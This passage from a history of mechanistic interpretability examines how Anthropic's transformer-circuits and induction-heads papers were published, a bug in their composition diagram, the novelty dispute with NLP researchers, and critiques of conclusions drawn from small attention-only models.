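The framework paper appears never to have gone to a conference, a journal or arXiv, the preprint server where most machine-learning researchers post their work. Its recommended citation lists only the Transformer Circuits Thread. The induction-heads paper went onto arXiv on 24 September 2022, six and a half months after its release. That made it easier to find and cite, but arXiv doesn't referee papers.

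### What critics objected to, and when

Few written objections to the format are on record from 2021 and 2022. The commenters under Hubinger's post didn't raise the issue. Complaints with a named source and a date begin in 2023, and most concern later papers or the field as a whole.

Stephen Casper, a safety researcher at MIT, made the plainest objection to the lack of independent referees in May 2024, when he reviewed a new Anthropic paper on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May*, praised the experiments but thought the paper oversold them. He also faulted it for leaving out earlier work on interpretability illusions, explanations that look convincing on one set of examples but fail on others. He wrote that peer review normally mitigates such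 problems, but that Anthropic "does not participate in" it. The company's announcements and a *New York Times* article had carried the results to the public on the day of release.

Casper also blamed this kind of publicity for a policy memo that claimed the AI sector had solved the "black box" problem. Commenters replied that the people who wrote the memo were responsible for the claim, and pointed out that Olah had spoken of many remaining challenges. One commenter thought hype could even be useful because it attracts sharp criticism.

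His charge of overselling fits the 2022 paper less well, since Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence and called the case for large models circumstantial. But authors may be generous when they grade themselves, and an independent referee might well have asked why they rated a coincidence in timing as "medium" evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. A careful referee might also have noticed that the paper gives two different layers for one of its example heads.

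Outsiders also had no access to the models. Anthropic released PySvelte, a library for interactive figures, but only described Garcon, the tool its researchers used to look inside large models. Readers of the framework paper did get full lists of the largest entries in the weight tables of several models, so they could check whether the examples in the text were typical. The lack of access mattered little for the small models, because anyone with modest resources could train similar ones, as Scherlis's group did. It mattered more for the claims about large models, because nobody outside the company could study the largest ones or the snapshots saved during their training. A commenter under Casper's post similarly said of the 2024 paper that independent researchers could run some of the missing tests but not the scaling experiment. Conference review wouldn't have solved this, since referees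 don't usually get access to a company's private models either.

Web publication could also make work hard to find. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field, the NLP researchers Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report that until mid-2023 most mechanistic interpretability research circulated on blogs, forums, Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops, and rarely reached arXiv or an academic venue. As a result, many NLP researchers didn't know that the mechanistic interpretability community was growing, and its members may have taken the NLP researchers' absence from the forums for a lack of interest.

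This problem affected the two Anthropic papers less than most. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the discovery of induction heads excited NLP researchers, and that reading lists in popular guides to the field often start in 2021 or 2022. Newcomers instead risked missing earlier work. NLP researchers complained publicly about this neglect, but the posts that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote all date from 2023 and 2024 and are part of the dispute over novelty.

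### How good the replies are

The simplest reply to these objections is that publishing on the web is faster. The induction-heads paper came out eleven weeks after the framework paper, and conferences often take longer than that to decide on a submission. This speed matters most when other people are waiting to build on a result, as Redwood's researchers and Lieberum were.

Interactive figures are another real benefit of publishing on the web. In the framework paper, a reader can isolate one attention head, point at a token and see where the head attends. Elhage and colleagues argued that without such tools researchers have to rely on summary statistics, which can capture very little of something as complicated as a neural network. Distill's editors noted that arXiv supported only PDFs. But interactive figures are a better reason for using a website than for skipping review, because authors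 can publish an interactive version and submit a plain one to a conference. Anthropic made a plain version of the induction-heads paper for arXiv.

Olsson and colleagues had a further reason to publish without peer review: they wanted to establish a norm of reporting indirect evidence before it is conclusive. A referee who expects a finished result might have rejected their argument about large models, or made them cut it, and other researchers would then have had no stated hypothesis to test. But the norm works only if readers keep the caveats in mind, and Pope omitted the "might" from the invitation he sent to his reading group on the day of release.

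### The bug in the composition diagram

The framework paper contained one known technical error of some consequence, and it makes a useful test of what a referee could have caught. It affected the diagram that shows, for the two-layer model, how strongly each second-layer head reads what each first-layer head has written. For K-composition, where the later head reads it into its keys, the paper measures this strength as

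$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F\;\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}$$

Here $h_1$ is the first-layer head and $h_2$ is the second-layer head. The Frobenius norm $\lVert M\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $M$, so it measures the matrix's overall size. By default, the authors then subtracted the value expected for random matrices of the same shape.

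Written out in full, the product in the numerator is $W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V$, with the first two matrices from $h_2$ and the last two from $h_1$. In a typical model from the paper this is a 768 × 768 matrix, although each head works in only 64 dimensions. If one moves a factor from one end of the product to the other, the result is a 64 × 64 matrix, which is much cheaper to handle. For some purposes the shortcut is valid. For any square matrices $A$ and $B$ of the same size, $\mathrm{Tr}(AB) = \mathrm{Tr}(BA)$, where the trace Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and $AB$ and $BA$ also have the same eigenvalues. Anthropic's software applied the shortcut to the Frobenius norm as well, where it fails. Take

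$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Multiplying in the two orders gives

$$AB = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad BA = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Both products have trace 1 and eigenvalues 1 and 0. But $\lVert AB\rVert_F = \sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.24$, while $\lVert BA\rVert_F = 1$. The reason is that the squared norm of $M$ is $\mathrm{Tr}(M^T M)$, which depends on the singular values of $M$ and not on its eigenvalues. Moving factors around inside that trace gives

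$$\lVert AB\rVert_F^2 = \mathrm{Tr}(A^T A\, B B^T), \qquad \lVert BA\rVert_F^2 = \mathrm{Tr}(B^T B\, A A^T)$$

and these are different quantities, 5 and 1 in the example. Olah's correction suggests that whoever wrote the code may have carried over the rule for eigenvalues to singular values.

The software computed either $\lVert W_K W_O W_V W_Q^T\rVert_F$ or $\lVert W_V W_Q^T W_K W_O\rVert_F$. Both contain the product $W_V W_Q^T$, which the intended formula doesn't. This product is large when the first head reads from the same part of the residual stream as the second head's query. Induction heads work this way because they compare the current token with copies of earlier tokens. The faulty measure therefore responded very strongly to induction heads and filtered out most other composition, which made the model look tidier than it was.

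In the corrected diagram, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. This contradicts the paper's statement that the model has significant composition with only one first-layer head. The correction doesn't undermine the account of induction heads, because the other evidence for it didn't depend on the diagram. The authors had tested the heads on repeated random tokens, and their check for copying used eigenvalues, for which the shortcut is valid. Scherlis's group also found that K-composition with the previous-token head dominated in models it had trained.

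A referee probably wouldn't have caught the bug. The formula in the paper was right, the diagram agreed with the theory, and the mistake was in supporting software that referees seldom read. Someone with access to the model could have found it by recomputing the diagram from the weights, so the episode is a better argument for releasing weights and code than for peer review. It also counts in favour of the authors, who explained the error in detail, and of the web format, which let them put a notice beside the faulty diagram where later readers will see it. Olah doesn't say who found the bug, and one corrected error doesn't show how many remain.

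### The argument for not publishing at all

Some safety researchers worried that interpretability results were reaching too many people. Understanding a system usually makes it easier to improve, so published findings might help companies build more capable AI faster than they help anyone make it safe. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) examined this concern in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, with the induction-heads paper as their main evidence. Two recent papers on improving AI capabilities had cited it as a core motivation, and their authors confirmed this.

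Concern on Twitter about H3, short for Hungry Hungry Hippos, was one of the reasons for Hobbhahn and Chan's post, according to a comment under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a LessWrong post about H3. H3 is an architecture that largely replaces attention with a method whose computation grows more slowly as texts get longer. Its researchers were interested in associative recall, a task in which a model sees pairs of items and must then supply the partner of one of them. This is very close to what an induction head does, and they sketched a two-layer attention model for the task based on the construction in the induction-heads paper. The paper on Hyena, a later architecture that builds on H3, also credits Olsson and colleagues. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* nevertheless concludes that the H3 and Hyena papers will probably not bring advanced AI much closer. The H3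 researchers might also have arrived at a similar design without the Anthropic paper.

Hobbhahn and Chan proposed that researchers match the audience to the risk rather than keep everything secret. A foundational insight might first go to a few trusted people in a private document, while a paper that only finds another circuit could go anywhere. Between these extremes they placed the alignment forums, then arXiv, then conferences, and they remarked that blog posts, however good, usually don't count as research in academia. They accepted that publishing improves quality, because authors check their findings more carefully when they expect readers, and they get feedback. They also admitted that interpretability had so far led to very few gains in capability, but thought this might be because the tools were still too weak to be of much use.

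They printed the views of several colleagues, who disagreed with one another. Nanda shared the concern about direct effects and named induction heads as an example, but he thought worrying about indirect effects was paralysing. He also thought researchers should think more about which projects they take on. Casper made the related point that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it.

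The debate continued in the comments under *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*. One side argued that publishing must help safety more than capabilities, because so few people work on interpretability compared with the number working on capabilities. Others replied that any understanding deep enough to help align a network would help improve it to roughly the same degree. Much depends on how the field makes progress. Keeping research within a small group would do little harm if progress requires one great insight, but far more if it requires good tools, because software improves when thousands of people use it, report problems and fix them. The induction-heads paper was more like a tool than a single great insight. Its main value to others was as a set of claims and measurements that they could test on their own models, and they could not have run those tests if Anthropic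 had shown the paper only to a trusted few.

### Conferences and the website since 2023

Most of the field moved towards more peer review. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that mechanistic interpretability researchers began to publish at the big machine-learning conferences in 2023 and held a workshop at ICML, one of these conferences, in 2024. They were slower to submit to the specialised NLP venues, although Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, publicly invited them to do so in 2023. A restrictive preprint policy at the main NLP conferences had put some people off, but the organisers have since dropped it.

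*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a long survey of the field, appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal. Three of its co-authors, Joshua Batson, Jack Lindsey and Jeff Wu, gave Anthropic as their affiliation, and Casper was also a co-author. His remark that the company stays out of peer review is therefore no longer true of all its interpretability researchers, though it still describes how they release their main results. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of one of Anthropic's commercial models, used the same web format in March 2025. The site was still active in the summer of 2026, when RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automatic relay of its feed, listed a new article dated 6 July.

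Peer review has not always settled disputes. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe two refereed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same neural network behaviour. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare. Each set of referees had seen only one of the two papers, which could look sound on its own and still conflict with the other.

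Lan and colleagues want to keep peer review and add continuous review. Researchers would post replications, failed replications, criticisms and partial results on a shared platform, where others could find and extend them. Over time, the community would turn what it learned into guidelines. They argue that this material is now scattered across forums, Twitter threads and Discord servers, and that some of it is at risk of being deleted. The proposal is untested, and they acknowledge that the platform would be of little use unless enough people took part. Distill, which also offered continuing review after publication, closed because its volunteers could no longer keep up with the work.

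## The dispute over novelty with NLP researchers

When the framework paper came out, NLP researchers had been analysing the internals of language models for at least five years. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018, and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) had an interpretability track at its main conference from 2020. Some of these researchers later accused the mechanistic interpretability community of reinventing their methods. The charge fits some parts of Anthropic's two papers much better than others, and the authors had conceded at the outset that several of the parts it fits were not new.

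### What the authors conceded

Elhage and colleagues didn't claim that any of their conceptual points was necessarily new, and they said that most of their mathematical observations weren't. Where they knew of no published precedent, they assumed that some researchers already knew the point. They credited one paper with deriving the same structure as their path expansion and another with a description of attention that shows the same tensor structure. They also credited the "logit lens", a method that the LessWrong user nostalgebraist had proposed. They thought their own contribution was to use this kind of mathematics for reverse engineering.

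"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" claims more novelty in its introduction than in its section on related work. The introduction offers "a new but mathematically equivalent way" to think about transformers, and it states that nobody had yet attempted a project comparable to the Circuits work for language models. NLP researchers had most reason to dispute the second claim, since it depends on which projects count as comparable.

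### The mathematics

The precedent for path expansion is very close. Nine months before the framework paper, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is Not All You Need*, took a network made only of attention layers and wrote its output as a sum over paths. Let the rows of $X$ be the token vectors, let $P_h$ be the attention pattern of head $h$, and let $W_h$ be the product of that head's value and output matrices. Leaving out bias terms, a network with $L$ layers computes

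$$\sum_{h_1,\dots,h_L} \left(P^L_{h_L}\cdots P^1_{h_1}\right) X \left(W^1_{h_1}\cdots W^L_{h_L}\right)$$

Each $h_l$ runs over the heads of layer $l$ and 0, which stands for skipping the layer. The matrices to the left and right of $X$ correspond to the two sides of $\otimes$ in the framework paper. Its term for two heads in sequence, $(A^{h_2}A^{h_1}) \otimes (W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1})$, is the same object in another notation. Dong and colleagues also merged the query and key matrices into a single $W_{QK}$.

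They also counted the paths. With $L$ layers of $H$ heads each, $\binom{L}{l}H^l$ paths pass through exactly $l$ heads. Two layers of 12 heads therefore give 1 path that skips both layers, 24 that use one head and 144 that use two. Elhage and colleagues called these pairs of heads "virtual attention heads" and found that they mattered little in their two-layer model, but suspected that larger models might use them more.

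The purpose of the earlier paper was quite different. Dong and colleagues wanted to know what happens to a very deep attention network without skip connections (the connections that let information bypass a layer) or MLP layers. They measured how far the token vectors differ from one another by subtracting from $X$ the closest matrix whose rows are all identical. For a network with one head per layer, they proved that this remainder, $\mathrm{res}(X)$, obeys

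$$\lVert \mathrm{res}(\text{output})\rVert \;\le\; \left(\frac{4\beta}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}\right)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}} \lVert \mathrm{res}(X)\rVert^{3^L}$$

Here $\beta$ limits the size of the weights and $d_{qk}$ is the dimension of the queries and keys. If the factor in brackets equals 1, a remainder of 0.1 shrinks to at most 0.001 after one layer and at most a billionth after two. All tokens end up with nearly the same vector. Skip connections can prevent this collapse because they add a path that bypasses every head and preserves the input.

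This result does not show what any particular head in a trained model does. The path formula does not explain the attention patterns, and the proof uses their dependence on the input only to bound the size of the effect. Elhage and colleagues added the embedding and unembedding matrices, which turn each path into a table that a person can read token by token. They also expanded the attention scores of the second layer, where K-composition appears. They therefore had good reason to credit others with the algebra while claiming its use on trained weights as their own contribution.

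Treating heads as separate and additive had an even longer history. *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019) contains pseudocode in which every head has its own output projection $P_h$. Its last line computes

$$y_d = \sum_h \sum_v P_{hdv}\, o_{hv}$$

where $o_{hv}$ is component $v$ of the output of head $h$. This is the sum $\sum_h W_O^h r^h$ from the framework paper with the indices written out. The paper by Shazeer and colleagues that the framework paper credits, *Talking-Heads Attention* (2020), describes multi-head attention as a sum of parallel attention layers and gives a shorter version of the code, which multiplies several arrays in one step. Engineers, then, already had the formula. They had little reason to use it to ask what a single head was doing.

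The logit lens came from the safety forums rather than from NLP conferences. It multiplies the residual stream at a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, $W_U x_i$, to see which tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. Elhage and colleagues relied on the same linear structure, but because the stream is only a sum of the outputs of the heads and neurons, they preferred to multiply out the weights and study each contribution separately rather than the stream itself.

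### Attention heads before 2021

NLP researchers had been sorting attention heads into types since 2019. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) recorded where each of the 144 heads in BERT, a model that fills in masked words using the text on both sides, attended in 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Four heads put more than half of their attention, on average, on the previous token. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, against 40.0% for the best rule that always picks a word at a fixed distance. Another linked phrases that refer to the same person or thing. It chose a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, against 52% for a rule that looks for the same main word, and it seemed able to match synonyms.

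That last head resembles an induction head, since it looks back for an earlier match and can match by meaning. But it attends to the match itself, whereas an induction head attends to the token after the match. Clark and colleagues also noticed that specialised heads often attend to a separator marker when their function doesn't apply. They suspected that this was a way of doing nothing, and found that small changes in attention to the marker barely affected the model's output. The induction heads in the framework paper use the first token of the text in the same way.

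Other groups also removed heads to see what would happen. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied translation models and found heads that attend to neighbouring words, heads that follow grammatical relations and one that picks out the rarest words in a sentence. They then multiplied each head's output by an adjustable gate and continued training with a penalty for every open gate, so that the least useful heads would be shut off. In an English–Russian model, they could remove 38 of the 48 heads in the encoder, the half of the model that reads the source sentence, and lose only 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard score of translation quality. The heads with recognisable functions were the last to be removed.

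Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, found that they could remove many heads from a trained model without much loss, and could reduce some layers to a single head. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, found that disabling certain heads in BERT even improved performance on language tasks, by up to 3.2 percentage points.

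Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that they were following earlier studies of attention heads. They saw the main difference as their goal, which was a complete mechanistic account rather than an empirical description of attention patterns. This is a reasonable contrast with much of what Clark's group did, but it undersells the work of Voita's and Michel's groups, who had already intervened on models by removing heads in 2019. Olsson and colleagues also removed heads in 2022, but they held the attention patterns fixed, followed the heads through training and measured the effect on in-context learning, which the translation and BERT studies hadn't set out to explain.

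### Swapping activations between prompts

Removing a head shows that it matters but not which information it carries. NLP researchers had a finer method by 2020, when Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues used causal mediation analysis to find the parts of a language model responsible for gender bias (*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*).

Take a prompt $x$ about a nurse, and let $b(x)$ measure how strongly it inclines the model towards one gender. Now change the prompt so that it states the person's gender outright, and call the result $x'$. The experimenter runs the model on $x'$ and saves what one head computes, $z(x')$. Then the experimenter runs the model on the original prompt but overwrites that head with the saved value. The effect of the head is the ratio

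$$\frac{b\big(x \text{ with } z \text{ set to } z(x')\big)}{b(x)}$$

A ratio near 1 means the head carries little of the information that changed. If the ratio is far from 1, the model's bias depends partly on what passes through the head, because the prompt and the model's other inputs stayed the same. The 2021 survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* presents this ratio as a way to find the heads most responsible for gender bias in a small GPT-2 model. Vig and colleagues found that the effects were concentrated in a small part of the network.

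Mechanistic interpretability researchers now call the technique activation patching and use it constantly. In their history of the field, Saphra and Wiegreffe credit Vig's group and Geiger and colleagues, both in 2020, with first using it on neural networks. They also point out that Nanda, in a popular guide to mechanistic interpretability, wrongly credited it to a 2022 paper on ROME, a method for editing what a model has learned. Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic but not ROME, even though ROME depends on it.

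That mistake is in Nanda's guide, not in Anthropic's two papers. The framework paper does describe a related procedure. To measure how much paths through several heads contribute, Elhage and colleagues ran a model repeatedly and replaced each head's output with the one saved from the previous run. They used the same text every time, so the procedure shows how much a set of paths lowers the loss. Unlike the experiment on gender bias, it can't show which fact in a prompt a head passes on.

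### The pair of heads and the phase change

The previous-token head, which is half of the induction circuit, was already familiar. Olsson and colleagues wrote that it seemed "widely accepted" that such heads form in many transformer language models. Earlier researchers had not explained what a later head does with the information a previous-token head has copied.

An attention map shows where a head attends but not what it writes or which later head reads it, so it gives little hint of the head's role in a circuit. A previous-token head, for example, appears as a diagonal stripe that is the same for every text. Kovaleva and colleagues included such stripes among the five visual types into which they sorted BERT's attention maps. They attributed the stripes to the model's general training on text, and expected the irregular maps to be more likely to capture linguistic features. But the head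 that produces the stripe is essential to the induction circuit, because a later head uses its output.

The dispute over novelty also bears on an older argument in NLP over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Elhage and colleagues offered a partial answer for models without MLP layers. They argued that one can take a head's attention pattern at face value when the head acts alone, but that the pattern may mislead when heads feed into one another's queries, keys or values. Wiegreffe had taken part in the older argument in 2019. She and Saphra credit the induction-heads paper with going beyond earlier descriptions of single predictable heads by explaining how pairs of heads interact.

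Olsson and colleagues found one more partial precedent themselves. In translation and speech recognition, researchers had often seen a model attend to the word or sound it was about to translate or transcribe. An induction head similarly attends to the token it is about to copy. The similarity was easy to miss because the usual diagrams label each step with the token the model produces, not the token it has just read.

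Researchers also knew by 2022 that models can change suddenly. Power and colleagues had described "grokking", in which a network jumps from chance performance to perfect generalisation during training. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that one-layer transformers don't follow the same scaling laws as deeper ones, and Olsson and colleagues thought induction heads might explain the difference. NLP researchers, including Saphra, had studied how language models develop during training since at least 2019. Olsson's group made a narrower claim, that theirs was, as far as they knew, the first mechanistic account of a phase change in machine learning. Saphra and Wiegreffe list the earlier NLP work on training but don't contest that claim. The strongest claims to novelty in the two papers are therefore the two-head circuit and the discovery of when it forms.

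### The quarrel over "mechanistic"

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four ways in which researchers use the word:

- In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic interpretability finds the causal mechanisms inside a network that turn its input into its output.
- In the broad technical sense, it is any research that describes a model's internals.
- In the narrow cultural sense, it is whatever the mechanistic interpretability community produces.
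- In the broad cultural sense, it is all interpretability research in AI, especially on language models.

The technical senses of "mechanistic" do not follow the division between the two communities. The gender bias experiments meet the narrow sense because they intervene on a model's internal components, but Belinkov of BlackboxNLP was one of their authors. Saphra and Wiegreffe use induction heads as their example of a mechanism in this sense. Some researchers want a stricter standard that requires an explanation of the whole causal path from input to output. Induction heads would fail it, because one would also have to explain how a model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to an earlier token to predicting "B".

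Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the confusion to the term's origin in computer vision. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his group's work on circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a classifier and were then the dominant method. The circuits work was a real departure in vision, but saliency had never been dominant in NLP, where researchers already studied neurons, attention and internal representations, sometimes with causal experiments. When Olah's group turned to language in 2021, NLP researchers were pursuing similar aims under other names.

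The two fields already had little contact. Saphra had earlier counted citations in ICML's 2020 proceedings and found that more than three times as many papers cited CVPR, the main vision conference, as cited any ACL conference. Many of the newcomers came from outside machine learning. Arguments about existential risk from AI had drawn them in, and their habit of publishing on forums helped keep the two groups apart.

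The charge of reinvention is about more than credit, because a researcher who doesn't know the older NLP papers is likely to repeat their mistakes. NLP researchers had already found problems with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property such as a word's part of speech from a model's internal vectors. Without careful design, many probes seemed to extract more from random vectors than from trained ones, so a successful probe proved little. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, newer work on linear probes and sparse autoencoders has many of the same problems, including the lack of causal evidence.

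This argument is weaker against Anthropic's two papers than against the field that grew up around them. Elhage and colleagues deliberately avoided probing. They discussed earlier work on attention heads, admitted that they couldn't do justice to research on BERT as a whole, and sent readers to a review of it, though later readers could still ignore these references. Their term "skip-trigram", named after the "skip-gram" of a classic paper on word embeddings, also shows some familiarity with NLP.

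### Who the complaints were about

Saphra and Wiegreffe quote several complaints that NLP researchers posted on Twitter in 2023 and 2024. The complaints were largely about things other than the framework and induction-heads papers. Saphra and Wiegreffe introduce them as frustration with people who didn't know the work that came before Anthropic's 2021 articles, but they mention the articles to date the work those people had missed.

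In 2023 Belinkov welcomed a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on interpreting and controlling language models through their internal representations. He called it important but objected that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the missing work included direct precedents and better baselines.

Other posts mention a subject without naming the paper they were responding to. Yoav Artzi was reminded of an example from a 2014 paper on word meanings by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg. He said current language models probably do the same thing much better, but thought the ability was "likely not new". Jacob Andreas joked in 2023 that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Tim Davidson wrote in 2024 that it was both exciting and concerning to watch the mechanistic community rediscover manifolds with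 non-trivial topologies, and he recommended earlier work that would let people skip some steps. These subjects don't match papers about copying circuits in attention heads. Shauli Ravfogel's remark that some work had been "published in the past" also dates from 2023, more than a year after the framework paper.

In 2023, Saxon made a broader complaint about a "contingent of people studying LLMs" who didn't engage meaningfully with the literature from ACL conferences. This complaint is about a group's reading habits, so one can't test it against any single paper. The posts are good evidence of resentment in 2023 and 2024, but little evidence of what NLP researchers thought of induction heads in 2022. Saphra and Wiegreffe gave more direct testimony about that year, recalling that the discovery excited their field, though they wrote this two years later.

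### Replies from the mechanistic side

In the induction-heads paper, Olsson and colleagues had already given a definition that could serve as a reply. They called mechanistic interpretability a subset of interpretability that focuses on systematically characterising a network's internal circuitry. By this definition, the older methods are related but have a different aim. For example, a probe can show that a model represents a word's part of speech without showing how the model computes it or what it does with the result. The definition fits the two Anthropic papers well but fits the mechanistic interpretability community less well, because that community later took up probes and even returned to gradient-based methods, which include saliency maps.

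Nanda, by contrast, avoided a strict technical definition in his guide and wrote that the field "feels distinct" in its culture, research taste and standards of evidence. Taste can affect research, since a group that cares most about reverse engineering will choose smaller models and keep working on a head after others would have labelled it and moved on. But by defining the field this way, Nanda gives up the claim that its methods are new and makes its boundary hard for outsiders to see. Andreas wrote in 2024 that the distinction seemed to depend mainly on "the authors' social network". Saphra and Wiegreffe draw much the same conclusion, and in their history they assign papers to a community by the lead authors' background.

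They do see some differences in interests. NLP researchers draw more on linguistics and automata theory, the mathematics of simple abstract machines, while the mechanistic community focuses more on circuits and how they form in training. Each side has also done some of the other's kind of work.

The two groups discussed the divide at BlackboxNLP in December 2023, where the organisers had invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to join a panel on it. Nanda conceded there that his community was neglecting the specialised NLP venues. In slides for a talk at the workshop a year later, Saphra and Wiegreffe reported that members of the mechanistic community still rarely attended it or the ACL conferences, despite outreach.

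### Relations since 2024

In other cases, the two groups have had closer contact. Nanda and Atticus Geiger, whose group had helped pioneer activation patching, were both among the organisers of ICML's first workshop on mechanistic interpretability in 2024. NLP researchers also began to call their own work mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this partly to incentives, because students and funders were keen on the field, and they credit the newcomers with much of its popularity. Olah and Nanda both gave them feedback on the paper before it came out.

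By 2026, when ICML again hosted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, many safety researchers used the term for any technique that looks inside a model, including linear probes. Some now call the original project of reverse engineering "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability. The broader usage covers most of what NLP researchers were doing before 2021, which makes the old boundary harder to defend. Critics on the safety forums still ask why the mechanistic interpretability community neglects outside work, and their examples now include research on explainable AI and causal discovery as well as NLP.

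## Doubts about reasoning from small attention-only models

The framework paper analyzed toy models used only in research, so its value depends on whether circuits found in models with one or two attention layers and no MLP layers help to explain large models. Elhage and colleagues thought they would, because attention heads in models with MLP layers still read from and write to the residual stream, and so can still act directly on one another and on the token embeddings. The group had also seen induction heads in large models. But because of the MLP layers, it expected its method to apply to less than a third of a normal model's parameters.

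One can doubt the inference from small attention-only models to large models in three ways. Large models might not contain the induction circuit, or it might account for little of what they do. Or the circuit might be present and important, but the method that found it might require too much work from human experts to succeed on the rest of a large model. Answering one doubt may not settle the others. For example, finding induction heads in a large model doesn't show that anyone can reverse-engineer its other parts.

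### Toy problems and hand-picked tasks

Räuker, Ho and colleagues had raised the doubt about scale by July 2022 in *Toward Transparent AI* (2022). They reviewed more than 300 works on interpretability and called the status quo in the field "largely unproductive". They wrote that many successes of circuits research had "focused on toy models and involved intensive effort from human experts", and they thought that future methods would probably have to automate some of that effort to be of practical use. A small network that does a simple task has few applications, and engineers can often replace it with a model that is easy to interpret from the start.

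They also objected to cherry-picking. If researchers present only the circuits that are easiest to explain, readers will overestimate the method, and the field may come to favour methods that work only on simple computations. The survey recommended testing methods on subtasks chosen at random or by an adversary, and stating explicitly when a method works only in limited cases.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" did rely on toy models and expert effort, but the charge of cherry-picking fits it less well, because it examines all the heads in a small model and includes long lists from the weight tables. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" did pick out three heads in its 40-layer model, though it rates them as evidence of plausibility only.

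Stephen Casper, one of the survey's lead authors, developed the criticism in the "Engineer's Interpretability Sequence", a series of blog posts that Filan discussed with him on a podcast in May 2023. Casper named both Anthropic papers among his targets. He complained that researchers in this tradition rarely explained why they had chosen a task, so readers couldn't tell how many others they had tried and dropped. He also thought the tasks gave the researchers an unrealistic advantage. He argued that if a person can easily guess the algorithm, the problem didn't need a neural network, and that the failures that matter for safety are unlikely to have such simple causes.

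Casper thought the hard part of mechanistic interpretability was coming up with the right hypothesis about what a network computes. He compared this to program synthesis, the difficult problem of automatically writing programs to meet a specification. Toy tasks avoid the difficulty because a human supplies the hypothesis. In a forum comment, Casper said that the safety community's failure to see this had led to "a lot of unproductive work on toy problems". He still considered the research valuable and found its explanations of individual circuits fairly convincing, but he objected that such work took up most of the field's effort and had produced few tools that engineers could use.

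One reader replied that solving toy problems has often led scientists to theories that worked on real ones. Casper agreed, but said that toy problems in this field are of an easier kind because people can write the solution themselves. He added that after about six years of circuits research, he saw no clear trend towards competitive engineering tools. Some defenders of interpretability partly shared his concern. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford blog post, argues that deep causal theories have always proved useful in science and engineering, but also urges researchers to analyse problems that matter instead of "choosing only toy problems".

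The argument from the history of science shows only that toy models can be useful. Whether these models were useful depends on how accurate the account of induction heads is, even in a toy model, and on what researchers found when they looked for the same circuit in other models.

### Testing the account inside a toy model

Redwood Research, where Scherlis had replicated some of the findings, tested the account more strictly with its own method. *Causal Scrubbing*, which introduced the method, starts from the observation that any explanation of a circuit implies that some of the activity inside the model doesn't matter. If the explanation is right, replacing that activity with whatever the model computes on an unrelated text should leave the predictions as good as before.

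The researchers used a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads in each layer, two of which they identified as induction heads. They rewrote the model's computation so that every path into these heads could receive a different text. Paths that mattered according to the hypothesis received the real text, and all other paths received an unrelated one. The simple account of induction makes three claims about the paths:

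- The query comes only from the embedding of the current token.
- The key comes only from the previous-token head, which always attends one position back.
- The value comes only from the embedding of the attended token.

The test used only texts whose last token was of a kind for which induction usually helps. On these, the intact model had a loss of 0.160. With the induction heads running entirely on unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. If $L$ is the loss under some hypothesis, the share recovered is

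$$\frac{0.213 - L}{0.213 - 0.160}$$

The simple account recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* then revises the account step by step. Its results for the queries, keys and values, first separately and then together, were as follows:

| What the induction heads may use from the real text | Queries | Keys | Values | Together |
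|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the paths in the simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also what other first-layer heads write about the current and previous tokens, with attention weights from the unrelated text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The same, but with the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| The same, but with the previous-token head and the heads that look for copies of the current token left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
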